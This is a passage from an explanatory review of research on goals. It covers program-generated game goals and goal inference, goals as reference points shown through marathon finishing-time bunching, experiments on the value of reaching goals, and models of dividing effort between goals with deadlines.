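The search began with random programs, not human games, and tried about 6.1 million candidates. It filled every cell, and half of the resulting games had a higher fitness than the median human game. Drawing the same number of programs at random filled only 251 cells. When the search used the features based on the recordings of play, people had at some point achieved every part of 76 per cent of the generated games, compared with 29 per cent without those features.

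### How people rated the games

The 98 human games occupy just 47 of the 2,000 cells. Davidson and colleagues call a generated game "matched" if it shares a cell with a human game and "unmatched" if it does not. They asked 100 new participants to rate 30 games of each kind, including 30 human ones, without saying which were which. GPT-4, a language model, turned all the programs into plain English so that the wording would not give away their origin. These are the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5:

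| Rating | Human | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Fun to watch | 2.39 | 2.31 | 2.02 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

After allowing for differences between raters and between individual games, the researchers found no significant difference between human and matched games on any of these ratings, or on two others for difficulty and helpfulness. Unmatched games were harder to understand, less fun and less human-like than both. The researchers had dropped the ten games with the lowest fitness from an original 40 unmatched games, which probably narrowed the gap.

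The matched games were not simply copies. Of the recordings in which someone had carried out part of either game in a pair, an average of only 35 per cent fitted both games.

The similar ratings are weaker evidence than they look, however. The human games averaged only 2.81 for human-likeness, below the midpoint of the scale, and raters agreed only slightly. GPT-4's descriptions may have made all the games sound somewhat artificial. When the researchers compared games of equal fitness, human games were rated more human-like than matched ones, though the difference just missed significance (P = 0.056). The fitness function may therefore miss something that people notice.

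Some of the unmatched games show what that might be. In one, the player throws golf balls at a bin and stacks blocks, and the score is the number of correct stacks minus four times the number of golf balls that land in the bin. Five stacks and one golf ball in the bin score 5 − 4 = 1, so the player does best by missing the bin. Each part of the program makes sense on its own, but the parts do not fit together. Another, more inventive unmatched game gives 40 points for each dodgeball in the bin, multiplied by the number of CDs or credit cards in it, plus one point per throw. Two dodgeballs and three CDs are worth 240 points before counting throws.

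The study shows that programs can describe many invented goals and that a computer can recombine their parts into plausible new ones, but not that people have such programs in their heads. People also don't try six million games before suggesting one, as the computer did. The instructions favoured goals that suit a program, because every game had to have a score. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to write a program for a goal such as doing well in school.

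### Inferring a goal from play

If goals are programs, an observer could infer someone's goal by finding the program that best explains their actions. In 2025, Davidson, Todd and colleagues tried this in *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, using a simpler game where the player launches a ball at bins, boxes, portals and conveyor belts. Participants invented 394 goals and demonstrated each one, with instructions to take at least six shots. One goal gave 10 points for landing the ball in a basket and 2 for breaking a box.

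A shot consists only of a power from 1 to 100 per cent and an angle from 0 to 359 degrees, so a computer can score all 36,000 possible shots under every goal. The researchers gave near misses some credit and used a softmax to turn the scores into the probability of each shot. These probabilities give the likelihood of a person's shots under each candidate goal.

Suppose Ruth takes three shots. Goal A gives them probabilities of 0.0002, 0.0001 and 0.0002, and goal B gives them 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.00005. Her shots are eight times as likely under A as under B. If both goals were initially equally likely, the chance that she was pursuing A is 8/9.

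The method picked the right goal more often than chance when given between two and eight to choose from, and did so in all ten versions of the game, but Davidson and colleagues call it far from perfect. On goals held back from fitting, the average log probability of a shot was −9.61, compared with −10.49 for random aim. This makes a typical shot only about 2.4 times as probable under the method as under random aim.

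The task was also easier than inferring a goal in ordinary life, because the correct answer was always among the options. The method assumes that players want the highest score, although some may have been demonstrating a range of outcomes. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that such an assumption is necessary even with a more expressive language for goals.

Scoring every shot also showed how many points a slight error in power or angle would lose. After playing, participants rated goals as harder when this loss was larger, with a modest correlation of 0.22. Their ratings before playing showed no such link, so people who invent a goal may not know how hard it is until they try it.

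### Which situations count as the same

A scoring program starts from a given description of the room, including the balls, the bin and the rug. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) propose that a goal also determines how an agent divides up its experience. They borrow the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher from around the seventh century, who held that people group different objects together as cups because all of them can be used for drinking.

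In their example, someone is choosing between six routes to a park. If she only wants to get there, all six are equivalent. If she also wants coffee on the way, the routes that pass her favourite café form one group and the rest form another.

An experience is a sequence of observations and actions, and each way of behaving produces a probability distribution over experiences. A goal ranks these distributions. Two distributions are equivalent if each ranks at least as high as the other, and Amir and colleagues call each group of equivalent distributions a *telic state*. The agent learns by changing its behaviour until its experiences resemble those in a telic state it prefers.

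In Ruth's game, if every success counts, landing the red ball three times is equivalent to landing three different balls once each, because both score 3. If each ball counts only once, landing the red ball three times scores only 1, while landing three different balls still scores 3, so Ruth has to keep track of colours she could ignore before.

The definition can fail when Amir and colleagues make it more realistic by letting agents ignore small differences. Suppose three plans reach the café with probabilities of 0.80, 0.72 and 0.64, and the walker ignores differences of up to 0.1. The first plan is then equivalent to the second and the second to the third, but the first is not equivalent to the third, so the plans do not fall into the separate groups that the definition requires. The researchers avoid this problem in their worked example by using fixed cut-offs.

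No one has yet tested the proposal directly. Amir and colleagues predict that agents built this way would learn faster than ordinary reward-based agents when food depends on visiting several places in order and on time, but they do not run the comparison. Choices alone would not distinguish the proposal from a scoring program, since equal scores are equally good under both. A better test might be to show people the same recordings of play under different scoring rules and ask which recordings seem alike, or what they remember of them.

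### Adopting a goal and giving it up

None of this explains why Ruth wants to throw balls into a bin. The fitness function measures whether a game resembles those people invent, not whether anyone would choose to play it. Davidson and colleagues suggest that later work add terms for curiosity or learning progress.

In *Modeling Goal Selection with Program Synthesis*, Byers, Zhao and Niv consider how an agent might choose a goal when planning for every option would take too long. They simulated a puzzle with 5,832 possible arrangements of three shapes. An ideal planner would have to solve the puzzle once for each arrangement to find the easiest goals. Their agent instead draws a short program, such as "three circles", from a grammar that favours symmetrical arrangements, and picks a goal that fits it. Its preferred goals largely overlapped with the planner's, but only because the puzzle's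 rules happened to make symmetrical arrangements easy to reach. Byers and colleagues did not test whether people choose goals this way.

Amir and colleagues point out that explaining the choice of a goal by its value is circular if the goal determines value. They suggest choosing goals whose telic states the agent can reach through limited changes in its behaviour. A chess player in the opening, for example, does better to aim at developing her pieces than at checkmate. This helps explain why people break large goals into manageable ones. But a goal under which every outcome is equally good would be the easiest to manage, so the agent still needs some reason to care which outcome occurs.

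The programs do not explain persistence either. Some of the invented games end after a set time or number of throws, but many have no ending condition, and Davidson and colleagues assume that these end when the player decides to stop. Ruth's program gives her one point for each success, no matter how many she has already had, and nothing in it predicts when she will stop playing.

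## Marathon times and goals as reference points

In Ruth's scoring program, the tenth ball in the bin is worth as much as the ninth. But if she sets out to land ten, the two may no longer be worth the same to her. Stopping at nine will feel like falling short, and an eleventh may hardly matter. In *Goals as reference points*, Heath, Larrick and Wu (1999) proposed that people generally treat results below their goal as losses and results above it as gains.

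### Gains and losses around a goal

The idea comes from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to explain how people choose between gambles. In classical economics, the value of an outcome depends on what a person ends up with. In prospect theory it depends on the distance x from a *reference point*, a level that the person treats as neutral:

v(x) = x^α, if x is zero or more

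v(x) = −λ(−x)^α, if x is below zero

If λ is above 1, a loss matters more than a gain of the same size, which is called *loss aversion*. If α is below 1, each further step away from the reference point matters less than the one before, which is called *diminishing sensitivity*. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated λ at 2.25 and α at 0.88 from people's responses to gambles.

Collins, in *Reference dependence*, reproduces one of the questionnaire problems that Heath and colleagues used. Sally and Trish usually do 25 sit-ups. One day Sally sets a goal of 31 and Trish a goal of 39, and both stop, very tired, after 35. If they compared themselves with a usual day, both would be ten sit-ups ahead and should feel the same. If they compare themselves with their goals, the 1992 estimates give:

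| | Distance from goal | Value | Value of one more sit-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally | +4 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| Trish | −4 | −7.6 | 1.7 |

Trish should therefore be more disappointed than Sally is pleased, and she has more reason to attempt a 36th. Her motivation should also grow as she nears her goal. Going from 20 sit-ups short to 19 short is worth 1.4, while the sit-up that reaches the goal is worth 2.25.

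Heath and colleagues concluded that goals have all three features of the value function: a reference point, loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity. But the question about Sally and Trish measures how people expect someone to feel, not how hard people work for their own goals.

### Why finishing times should pile up

Suppose Ruth now runs marathons and wants to finish in four hours. She gains 1 for every minute under four hours and loses 2 for every minute over, and running a minute faster takes 1.5 in effort. If she is on course for 4:05, speeding up by a minute saves her 2 for an effort of 1.5, so she speeds up. If she is on course for 3:58, speeding up by another minute would gain her only 1 for the same effort, so she doesn't. She would do better to slow down a little, since each minute slower saves her 1.5 in effort and loses her only 1.

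Without a goal, finishing a minute faster would matter about as much to a runner at 4:05 as to one at 3:58. Fitness varies gradually across runners, so the distribution of their finishing times should be smooth. If many runners share the goal of breaking four hours, finishing times should cluster just under it.

In *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2017) looked for such pile-ups in 9,789,093 marathon finishing times. Marathons suit the test because hardly anyone runs them for money. At Chicago in 2013, the slowest prize winner came 721st out of 39,122. Researchers can also identify round-number goals without asking each runner.

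The 2014 working paper of *Reference-Dependent Preferences* gives detailed results for 9,524,071 of these times. Allen and colleagues counted the runners who finished in the four minutes before each round number, and compared the count with a smooth curve fitted to the times on either side:

| Round number | Finishers in the four minutes before | Expected from the curve | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
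| 3:00 | 86,770 | 69,661 | 24.6% |
| 3:20 | 159,648 | 158,006 | 1.0% |
| 3:30 | 251,319 | 226,144 | 11.1% |
| 4:00 | 408,322 | 360,959 | 13.1% |
| 4:30 | 308,700 | 295,222 | 4.6% |
| 5:00 | 212,986 | 202,039 | 5.4% |

The contrast is sharper right around the four-hour mark: 92,970 runners finished in the last minute before it, but only 71,682 finished in the first minute after.

Allen and colleagues also had times from points along the course for 868,039 of the runners. These show that some runners plan for a round finishing time from the start. Three-hour pace means reaching 10 kilometres in 42 minutes 40 seconds, which is not itself a round number, yet 5.1 per cent more runners than expected were just inside that pace at 10 kilometres. The excess rose to 14.1 per cent at 40 kilometres and 28.2 per cent at the finish.

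The last rise comes from effort near the end of the race. Most runners slow down over the final 2.195 kilometres. Those on pace to finish between 3:55 and 4:02 slowed by 6 to 8 per cent, while those on pace for 3:45 to 3:55 or 4:05 to 4:15 slowed by about 8 to 11 per cent. Roughly a quarter of all runners sped up, compared with about 35 per cent of those who were right on pace for a round number.

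### Rewards, pacemakers and onlookers

Outside rewards could produce the same pattern. The Boston Marathon admits most of its runners by qualifying time, and these times are round numbers that depend on age and sex. But three hours has not been a qualifying time since 1989, and it has the largest excess in the table. When Allen and colleagues removed the runners for whom four hours was a qualifying time, the excess there stayed at about 14 per cent. At 3:10, a qualifying time for many young men, the excess fell from 7.2 to 5.0 per cent, so Boston explains some of the bunching there.

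Pacemakers, who run at a steady speed towards a round time in big races, do not seem to explain most of the bunching just under four hours. Runners who followed them to a four-hour finish should cross the line together, but at Chicago, where runners start many minutes apart, those who finished just under four hours after their own start crossed at widely scattered moments. The bunching also appears in races held before 1990, several years before the first organised pace team, and in races with fewer than 200 finishers, where the excess at four hours was 8.9 per cent. In those small races, finishers around the four-hour mark were on average about a minute and a half apart, so few can have kept pace by following another runner.

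Another possibility is that people read 3:59 as much faster than 4:00 because the first digit differs, as shoppers are thought to do with prices ending in 99. This would explain the four-hour mark but not the difference between 3:20 and 3:30. The tens digit of the minutes changes at both times, yet the excess is 1.0 per cent at 3:20 and 11.1 per cent at 3:30.

Allen and colleagues could not rule out that runners want to impress other people. A runner may not care about 3:59 herself but know that her coworkers will. In that case, someone is still judging the time against a round number, but the value function would describe her coworkers' reactions as much as her own.

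### Whether round numbers are the runners' real goals

The finishing times do not include each runner's goal. The best evidence on goals comes from a survey by Sackett, Wu, White and Markle at 15 large American marathons. According to Allen and colleagues, 86.3 per cent of the runners had a time goal. Of those goals, 27.8 per cent were whole hours, 49.4 per cent were whole or half hours, and 70.5 per cent were multiples of ten minutes.

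Round numbers are real goals for many runners, but only about a quarter of all runners aimed for a whole hour (0.863 × 0.278 = 0.24). The bunching at three and four hours comes from this minority, and looking for bunching misses runners with goals such as 3:47. Only about a quarter of runners with a goal beat it, so goals were not forecasts of finishing times.

Some runners probably adopted their round number during the race. Allen and colleagues looked at runners who were at least 15 minutes ahead of the pace for a given round number at halfway but then slowed badly. Their finishing times still bunched slightly at that number. At Chicago in 2007, when the temperature approached 32°C, only 3.2 per cent of the surveyed runners met their original goal, but the number of finishers still dropped sharply after 4:00, 4:30 and 5:00. If a runner can replace a goal she can no longer reach within an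 hour or two, a model that fixes the goal at the start will mispredict her later effort.

Bunching alone does not prove that the goals caused the effort. Sackett and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they asked some runners for their time goal before the race and others only for background details. Being asked about goals did not make runners more likely to have one, but it led experienced runners to set more ambitious goals, and they ran significantly faster. This is better evidence than bunching that a goal changes performance, though being asked may have affected runners in other ways too.

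Similar patterns appear outside marathons. In *Round Numbers as Goals* (2011), Pope and Simonsohn found that baseball players try to end the season with a batting average just above .300, and that students are more likely to retake the SAT, an American college admissions test, after scoring just below a round number. Batting averages and SAT scores could affect a career, so these results are harder to interpret than marathon times. Reference points also need not be round numbers. In *Personal Bests as Reference Points* (2018), Anderson and Green report that people try harder when they are just short of their personal best and are less motivated once they have beaten it. However, Allen and colleagues found little bunching at runners' previous times in the same marathon.

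### A kink or a jump

In Ruth's example, a minute is worth less once she is under four hours, but crossing that mark brings no bonus, so a graph of value against time would have a *kink* there. Reaching a goal might instead add value all at once, which would appear on the graph as a *jump*.

To compare the two, suppose that without a goal every minute is worth 1, and that each successive minute a runner gains costs her 0.1 more effort than the one before. She speeds up until the next minute costs more than it is worth. A kink doubles the value of every minute over four hours. A jump leaves the minutes alone and adds a lump of 5 for finishing within four hours:

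| Finishing time without a goal | With a kink | With a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 3:55 | 3:55 | 3:55 |
| 4:05 | 4:00 | 4:00 |
| 4:12 | 4:02 | 4:12 |
| 4:20 | 4:10 | 4:20 |

With either a kink or a jump at four hours, everyone who would have finished up to ten minutes late finishes in four hours instead. Slower runners still finish ten minutes faster with a kink, but a jump does not change their times. A jump should therefore leave a gap in finishing times just after four hours. The marathon data contain no such gap, but runners cannot control their pace exactly, and those who try for four hours and just miss would fill it.

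The changes of pace are more informative. Runners on course for 4:10 and those on course for 3:50 slowed by similar amounts. With a simple kink, the 4:10 group should have pushed harder, because each minute was worth twice as much to them. The similar slowing fits a jump better, or very strong diminishing sensitivity, although the slower runners may just have been more tired.

Allen and colleagues also fitted the value function to the bunching. At four hours, the best fit had λ = 1.77 and α = 0.15, with only 6 per cent of runners caring about the mark. That α is much lower than the 0.88 estimated from gambles, and it makes the curve almost a jump at the goal. Going from one minute over the goal to one minute under it adds 1 + 1.77 = 2.77 in value, while the next 15 minutes add only about 0.5.

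The fitted λ is not a reliable measure of loss aversion, because changing other parameters can have nearly the same effect. In one simulation, raising λ from 2.25 to 3 produced an excess of 33.0 per cent. Keeping λ at 2.25 and making effort costs rise less steeply produced an excess of 32.5 per cent and almost the same distribution of times. The example of Ruth's evenings had the same identification problem, with choice sensitivity in place of effort.

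Asking runners how satisfied they are and comparing their answers with their own goals is a better way to separate a kink from a jump. Allen and colleagues report that Markle, Wu, White and Sackett did this in 2014. Satisfaction fell faster below the goal than it rose above it, and it changed more slowly farther from the goal. It also jumped at the goal. Prospect theory's value function has no jump there, so it seems to leave out part of how a goal affects satisfaction.

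Higgins, Kanze and colleagues (2018), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, reviewed evidence that people are sometimes more sensitive to good outcomes than to bad ones, and suggested that they may use several reference points at once. Mellers and Yin (2023), in *Reference Point Theory*, call this reverse of loss aversion *gain seeking*. Suppose Ruth were gain seeking, with each minute under four hours adding 2 to the value of her finish and each minute over subtracting 1. She would speed up if she were on pace for 3:58 but not for 4:05. If runners in general were like her, fewer would finish close to their goals. The marathon data are evidence against gain seeking as a general description of runners, unless a jump in value at the goal is large enough to hide its effect.

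Goals might also help people who are not loss averse. Hsiaw (2014) modelled someone who gives too much weight to immediate costs and so tends to stop a project too early. In that model, a goal that serves as a reference point can keep her going even if gains and losses count equally. Evidence that goals increase persistence is therefore not, by itself, evidence for λ above 1.

### What achieving a goal is worth in money

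Marathon runners earn nothing for beating four hours, so we cannot tell from their times how much money they would give up to do it. *Quantifying the psychological value of goal achievement* describes an experiment that put goals in conflict with payment. In it, 81 students played short games with two goals, to finish with at least ten blue points and at least ten green points. Each choice had an 80 per cent chance of helping one colour and a 20 per cent chance of helping the other. Favouring the colour that was behind made a student more likely to achieve both goals, but also more likely to achieve neither.

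Every student who achieved both goals earned 10 dollars. Those who achieved just one earned 0, 2.50, 5, 7.50 or 10 dollars, depending on their group. In the 10-dollar group, the second goal brought no extra money, so a student who cared only about money should have made sure of achieving one.

Suppose that favouring the colour that is behind gives a 40 per cent chance of reaching both goals and a 30 per cent chance of reaching only one, while favouring the colour that is ahead gives chances of 10 and 80 per cent. If reaching one goal pays 10 dollars and reaching both pays no more, the first plan earns 7 dollars on average and the second earns 9. But if a student values reaching only one goal at 4 dollars and reaching both at 10, the plans are worth 5.20 and 4.20 dollars to her, so she tries for both.

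The researchers used a softmax to find the value of one goal that best explained each student's choices. In the group that got the full 10 dollars for one goal, students behaved as if one goal were worth about 60 per cent as much as both. When the task was to avoid losing points rather than gain them, the figure was about 40 per cent. In the 7.50-dollar group it was about 33 per cent, although one goal paid 75 per cent as much as both. These are averages, and some students valued the first goal more than its payment.

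An equal bonus for each goal could explain the 60 per cent. If every achieved goal felt like an extra 20 dollars, achieving one would be worth 30 dollars and achieving both would be worth 50, which gives 60 per cent. No bonus of this kind can explain 40 or 33 per cent, because achieving one goal would always be worth at least half as much as achieving two. Those students seem to have made achieving both their goal and counted one out of two as largely a failure.

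The amounts depend heavily on the set-up. Each student played 160 games and the computer paid out on one, picked at random, so a game was worth at most about 6 cents on average. The researchers expect that with payments ten times larger, students would have followed the money more closely. They also conclude that students worked harder than the payment required. The students did give up expected money to achieve both goals, but each game had a fixed number of choices, so the experiment did not test whether they would also have put in more effort.

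## Dividing time and effort between goals with deadlines

In the game with blue and green points, students had a fixed number of turns and chose which goal to favour on each one. Ruth faces the same problem when she promises to play two songs at a party in two weeks. One song has ten bars she can't play yet and the other has four. She can practise only one song an evening, and she may choose differently next week even if she still cares about both songs equally.

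### Expectancy multiplied by the gap

Expectancy theory, which Victor Vroom set out in 1964, explains why people choose one goal over another. In this theory, a person's motivation to pursue a goal is the value she places on pursuing it (its *valence*) multiplied by how likely she thinks she is to reach it (her *expectancy*). If either is zero, the goal does not motivate her, however high the other is. Noba's *Motives and Goals*, a psychology teaching text, describes commitment to a goal with the same product. But expectancy theory treats both numbers as fixed, so it does not predict that Ruth will change songs halfway through the fortnight.

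Control theory, which William Powers applied to psychology in 1973, deals with change over time and describes a person as a network of simple feedback units. Each unit compares a goal with the present state and prompts action to reduce the gap, much as a thermostat does. As Ruth learns more bars of a song, the gap shrinks and so does the push to practise it. But a unit that monitors only one song has no information about whether the other needs the evening's practice more.

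Vancouver, Weinhardt and Schmidt combined the two theories in *A Formal, Computational Theory of Multiple-Goal Pursuit* (2010). In their multiple-goal pursuit model, a person works at each moment on the goal with the highest expected utility:

expected utility = gap × importance × expectancy

The gap and the importance together make up the valence, so a goal becomes more pressing the further away it is. Expectancy depends on the time left before the deadline and the time the remaining work needs. In the 2010 version, expectancy was simply the first minus the second, with a minimum of zero. Ballard, Vancouver and Neal, in *On the pursuit of multiple goals with different deadlines*, explain the drawback. Someone with exactly enough time would have an expectancy of zero, although she would more likely think she had an even chance. Later versions use an S-shaped curve instead:

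expectancy = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (time left − time needed)))

The number s is her sensitivity to spare time. Suppose Ruth needs a day to learn each bar, both songs have an importance of 1, and s is 0.5 per day. She then catches a cold and does not practise for six days. With expectancies rounded to one decimal place, the model gives:

| Days left | Expectancy, ten-bar song | Expectancy, four-bar song | Utility, ten-bar song | Utility, four-bar song |
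|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.9 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

At first Ruth should practise the ten-bar song, because she can probably learn both and it needs more work. After her cold she should switch to the four-bar song, because she no longer has time to learn all ten bars of the other. If she had stayed healthy, she would have had only four of the ten bars left to learn by the eighth day before the party, and would then have alternated between the songs. The model therefore predicts a reversal mainly for people who fall behind.

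Vancouver and his co-authors built the model to explain an experiment that Schmidt and DeShon published in 2007. Participants made class timetables for students queuing at two fictitious colleges and tried to clear both queues before time ran out. New students kept joining unpredictably, so participants could easily fall behind. For most of the session, they tended to work on the college with more students waiting. As the deadline approached, they shifted towards the college with fewer.

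The simulations reproduced this reversal, and varying the parameters reproduced individual differences in when people switched. Since the model was designed around these data, the match shows only that its mechanism can produce the pattern. A 2009 study by Schmidt and Dolis provides more independent support. Its participants often favoured the more distant goal when they expected to reach both, and the nearer one when they did not.

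The reversal depends on multiplying by the size of the gap. *A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect* (2026) describes an artificial agent that also measures gaps and estimates its chance of closing them, but it calculates expected utility by multiplying only that chance and the goal's importance. With Ruth's expectancies and two equally important songs, such an agent would prefer the four-bar song from the start.

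### How an ideal planner would divide its turns

The model describes what people do, whether or not it is sensible. In *Departures From Optimality When Pursuing Multiple Approach or Avoidance Goals*, Ballard, Yeo and colleagues (2016) compared people's choices with those of an ideal planner that tries to reach as many goals as possible. They calculated the planner's choices by dynamic programming, which starts from the last decision and works backwards.

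Suppose Ruth is playing the points game and still needs one blue point and two green ones. On each turn, the colour she favours has an 80 per cent chance of gaining a point, and the other colour has a separate 20 per cent chance. On the last turn she cannot get two green points, so favouring blue brings 0.8 goals on average and favouring green brings 0.2. Once the planner knows what every position is worth with one turn left, it can work out the best choice with two turns left, then with three:

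| Turns left | Expected goals if she favours blue | Expected goals if she favours green |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.61 | 1.65 |

With three turns left, Ruth should favour green, the colour that is further behind, but with one turn left she should favour blue. The ideal planner therefore makes the same kind of switch as the people in the timetable experiment, so their switch may have been a good strategy.

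In the experiment, 20 people each played 144 rounds of between 11 and 24 turns. In half the rounds, they had two *approach goals*, to gain at least ten blue points and at least ten green points, and earned 3 pence for each goal they reached. In the other half, they had two *avoidance goals*, to stop each colour from falling below ten points. They started these rounds with more than ten points of each colour and lost 3 pence for each goal they failed. The researchers told them all the probabilities.

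People favoured the colour in the worse position on about 45 per cent of turns with approach goals, less often than the planner did, and on about 65 per cent with avoidance goals, more often than the planner did. Random mistakes would have moved both figures towards 50 per cent, so they do not explain this pattern. Favouring the colour in the better position is the cautious choice, and Ballard and his co-authors had predicted the pattern from prospect theory, in which people avoid risks when they stand to gain and take them when they stand to lose. On the scale of their statistical model, the departure from the planner's choices was about five times as large for approach goals as for avoidance goals.

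Whether these departures are errors depends on what the players wanted. The planner counts two goals as worth exactly twice as much as one. In the ten-dollar experiment in the previous section, students valued reaching one goal at more than half the value of reaching both when they could gain points, but at less than half when they could lose them. A planner with those values would, like the players, lean towards the leading colour in the first case and the trailing colour in the second. Ballard and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, and also that people may misjudge their chance of reaching both goals.

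The mistakes also cost participants little money. With three turns left in the example above, choosing the wrong colour lowers the expected number of goals achieved by 0.04, which is worth about a tenth of a penny at the experiment's rates.

### Goals with different deadlines

Both colours in the points game had the same deadline, as did the two college queues. When deadlines differ, the original model can oddly favour the goal that is due later. Suppose Ruth has two songs that each need five days of practice, one due in 10 days and the other in 20. The gaps are equal, but her expectancy is 0.92 for the earlier song and almost 1 for the later one. The utilities are therefore 4.6 and 5.0, so the model predicts that she will practise the later song.

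Decades of research suggest the opposite. In a 1967 experiment, people who had just enough time for a set of sums worked faster than people with plenty of time. People also value rewards less the longer they have to wait, which is called *temporal discounting*. Many studies of people support a *hyperbolic* curve for this, rather than the constant discount factor γ:

present value = value / (1 + k × delay)

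With k = 1 per week, 10 dollars in one week is worth 5 dollars now and 20 dollars in four weeks is worth 4, so Ruth would take the smaller sum. If both payments come ten weeks later, they are worth 0.83 and 1.33 dollars now, so she would take the larger sum. A constant discount factor never produces this switch, because ten extra weeks shrink both values by the same proportion. Experiments have found such switches in people.

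In 2018, Ballard and colleagues tested two ways of adding deadlines to the model. One replaces the gap with *time pressure*, which is the time needed divided by the time left. The other divides the expected utility by 1 + k × time left. With both changes and k = 0.1 per day, Ruth's earlier song has a utility of 0.23 and her later one has a utility of 0.08.

The researchers ran four experiments with a farming game. Participants managed two crops but could water only one a week. Each crop had to be at least 180 centimetres tall at the end of its growing season. One crop always started at 90 centimetres with 30 weeks to go, while the other varied. When a crop's season ended, a new crop replaced it. Otherwise, participants might have favoured the crop with the earlier deadline simply because they could tend the other one later.

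In the first experiment, with 48 people, a watered crop grew 6 centimetres a week on average. People generally favoured the varied crop more when its deadline was shorter. The exception was when this crop was 150 centimetres short of its target height and so needed about 25 weeks of watering. A short deadline then made success nearly impossible, and people tended to favour the crop slightly less.

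In the second experiment, with 36 people, the researchers held time pressure constant by making crops with shorter deadlines grow faster. People still favoured the shorter deadline, which the researchers took as strong evidence of discounting. In the third, with 42 people, the researchers varied time pressure separately. At short deadlines, people gave most attention to a crop under moderate pressure and less to one that was nearly safe or nearly hopeless. In the fourth, with 52 people, the researchers varied the deadline, the gap and the pressure together, and people again clearly preferred shorter deadlines.

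The researchers then fitted four models to all 178 people. They compared them by WAIC, which, like AIC, is better when lower:

| Source of urgency | Discounting | WAIC | People for whom it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (original model) | No | 215,355 | 15 |
| Gap | Yes | 210,491 | 25 |
| Time pressure | No | 210,870 | 15 |
| Time pressure | Yes | 205,800 | 123 |

The model with both changes clearly outperformed the others and reproduced the main trends in all four experiments. The original model could not reproduce them because nothing in it makes a nearer deadline more motivating.

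The evidence for discounting is weaker. To hold time pressure constant, the second experiment had to make crops with nearer deadlines grow faster. A crop 90 centimetres short of its target grew 18 centimetres per watering if it had 10 weeks left, but only 3.6 centimetres if it had 50. Some people may simply have liked watering the faster-growing crop. The third experiment provides some evidence against this, because crops under very low time pressure grew fastest and people did not favour them most. Each "week" in the game also lasted only one key press, so the discounting in these experiments may differ from impatience over real weeks.

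If the result carries over to ordinary work, someone with weekly reports to write will tend to neglect an important annual one. The researchers suggest setting earlier deadlines for parts of the annual report, or reserving fixed hours to work on it.

### Distance, time and rate

In the multiple-goal pursuit model, a goal is more pressing when it is far from being reached. The sit-up example in the previous section showed the opposite, since each sit-up was worth more as Trish came closer to her goal. Psychologists call this rise in motivation near the end the *goal gradient*. Both effects seem plausible, and a theory with only one of them will fail where the other is stronger.

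Ballard, Neal and colleagues (2022), in *A General Architecture for Modeling the Dynamics of Goal-Directed Motivation and Decision-Making*, put rival accounts of this kind into a single model, the GOAL architecture. It assumes that motivation depends on the distance left, the time left and the rate of progress needed to finish on time. Tsuda, Manalo and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient integration of personal factors into the international classification of functioning*, describe the perspectives that it compares. For approach goals, they come to this:

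| What matters | Perspective | When motivation is highest |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Discrepancy | Much remains to be done |
| Distance | Proximity | Little remains to be done |
| Time | Time to the deadline | The deadline is close |
| Required rate | Expectancy | The goal is easy |
| Required rate | Difficulty | The goal is hard |
| Required rate | Achievability | The goal is moderately hard |

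The architecture treats the motivational value of a goal as a weighted sum of the three gradients, with weights estimated from people's choices. Suppose Ruth has 8 days to learn four bars of one song and 20 days to learn ten bars of another. Both need half a bar a day, so the required rate favours neither. If she practises the ten-bar song, the effect of its greater distance must outweigh the effect of the other song's earlier deadline.

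The effects of distance to the goal, time left, and required rate of progress are hard to separate because the required rate is the distance divided by the time. An experimenter cannot change one of the three while holding the other two constant. Estimating their weights therefore requires many combinations of distance and time, and the estimates depend on the shape the model assumes for each gradient.

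Ballard and colleagues fitted the architecture to three experiments, which had 294 participants in total according to Tsuda and colleagues. People relied on distance and required rate, and less on time. This balance differed between approach and avoidance goals, and deadlines motivated people more when they were trying to reach something than when they were trying to avoid it. None of the six perspectives could explain the results alone.

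The researchers also analysed professional basketball, where teams must get ahead or stay ahead before time runs out. *Modelling the Dynamics of Goal-Directed Motivation and Decision Making*, a conference talk on two decades of these data, reports that decisions depended on all three gradients, whose weights changed with the type and importance of the goal. This extends the findings to skilled people in high-stakes settings. But scores are not randomly assigned, and teams that are far behind late in a game are often weaker, so the effect of distance is harder to isolate than in the laboratory.

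A model that contains six theories will usually fit better than any one of them, so its success is not very surprising. The weights are more informative because they can show when each theory applies. Tsuda and her co-authors would like to use the architecture to understand motivation after a stroke, but they note that nobody has yet tested it with stroke patients. It is also unclear how people choose between goals when they have little time to think. Alister, Ballard and Herbert point out in *Pursuing Multiple Goals under Time Pressure* that people seem to weigh competing goals analytically when they have time, but may not when they have to decide quickly.

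### When people choose the harder option

So far the choice has been which goal to work on. Ruth also has to decide how hard to work. Laboratory studies usually find that people treat effort as a cost and accept more of it only for a larger reward. A common formula for physical effort subtracts a multiple of the effort squared:

value = reward − c × effort²

Pisauro, Pollicino and colleagues (2026), in *Neural and computational mechanisms of effort under the pressure of a deadline*, tested whether a deadline can reverse this. They define *deadline pressure* as the share of the work remaining divided by the number of rounds left. At the start of an eight-round task, the pressure is 1/8, or 0.125. With 60 per cent of the work and four rounds left, it is 0.15.

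In the main version of the task, participants squeezed a hand grip to move a bar towards a target within eight rounds. In each round they chose between an easy squeeze, at 20 or 35 per cent of their maximum strength, and a hard one, at 50 or 70 per cent. The easy squeeze paid 4, 7 or 10 coins, and the hard one paid only 1 or 4 but moved the bar further. Participants kept their coins from those eight rounds if the bar reached the target in time and lost them all otherwise.

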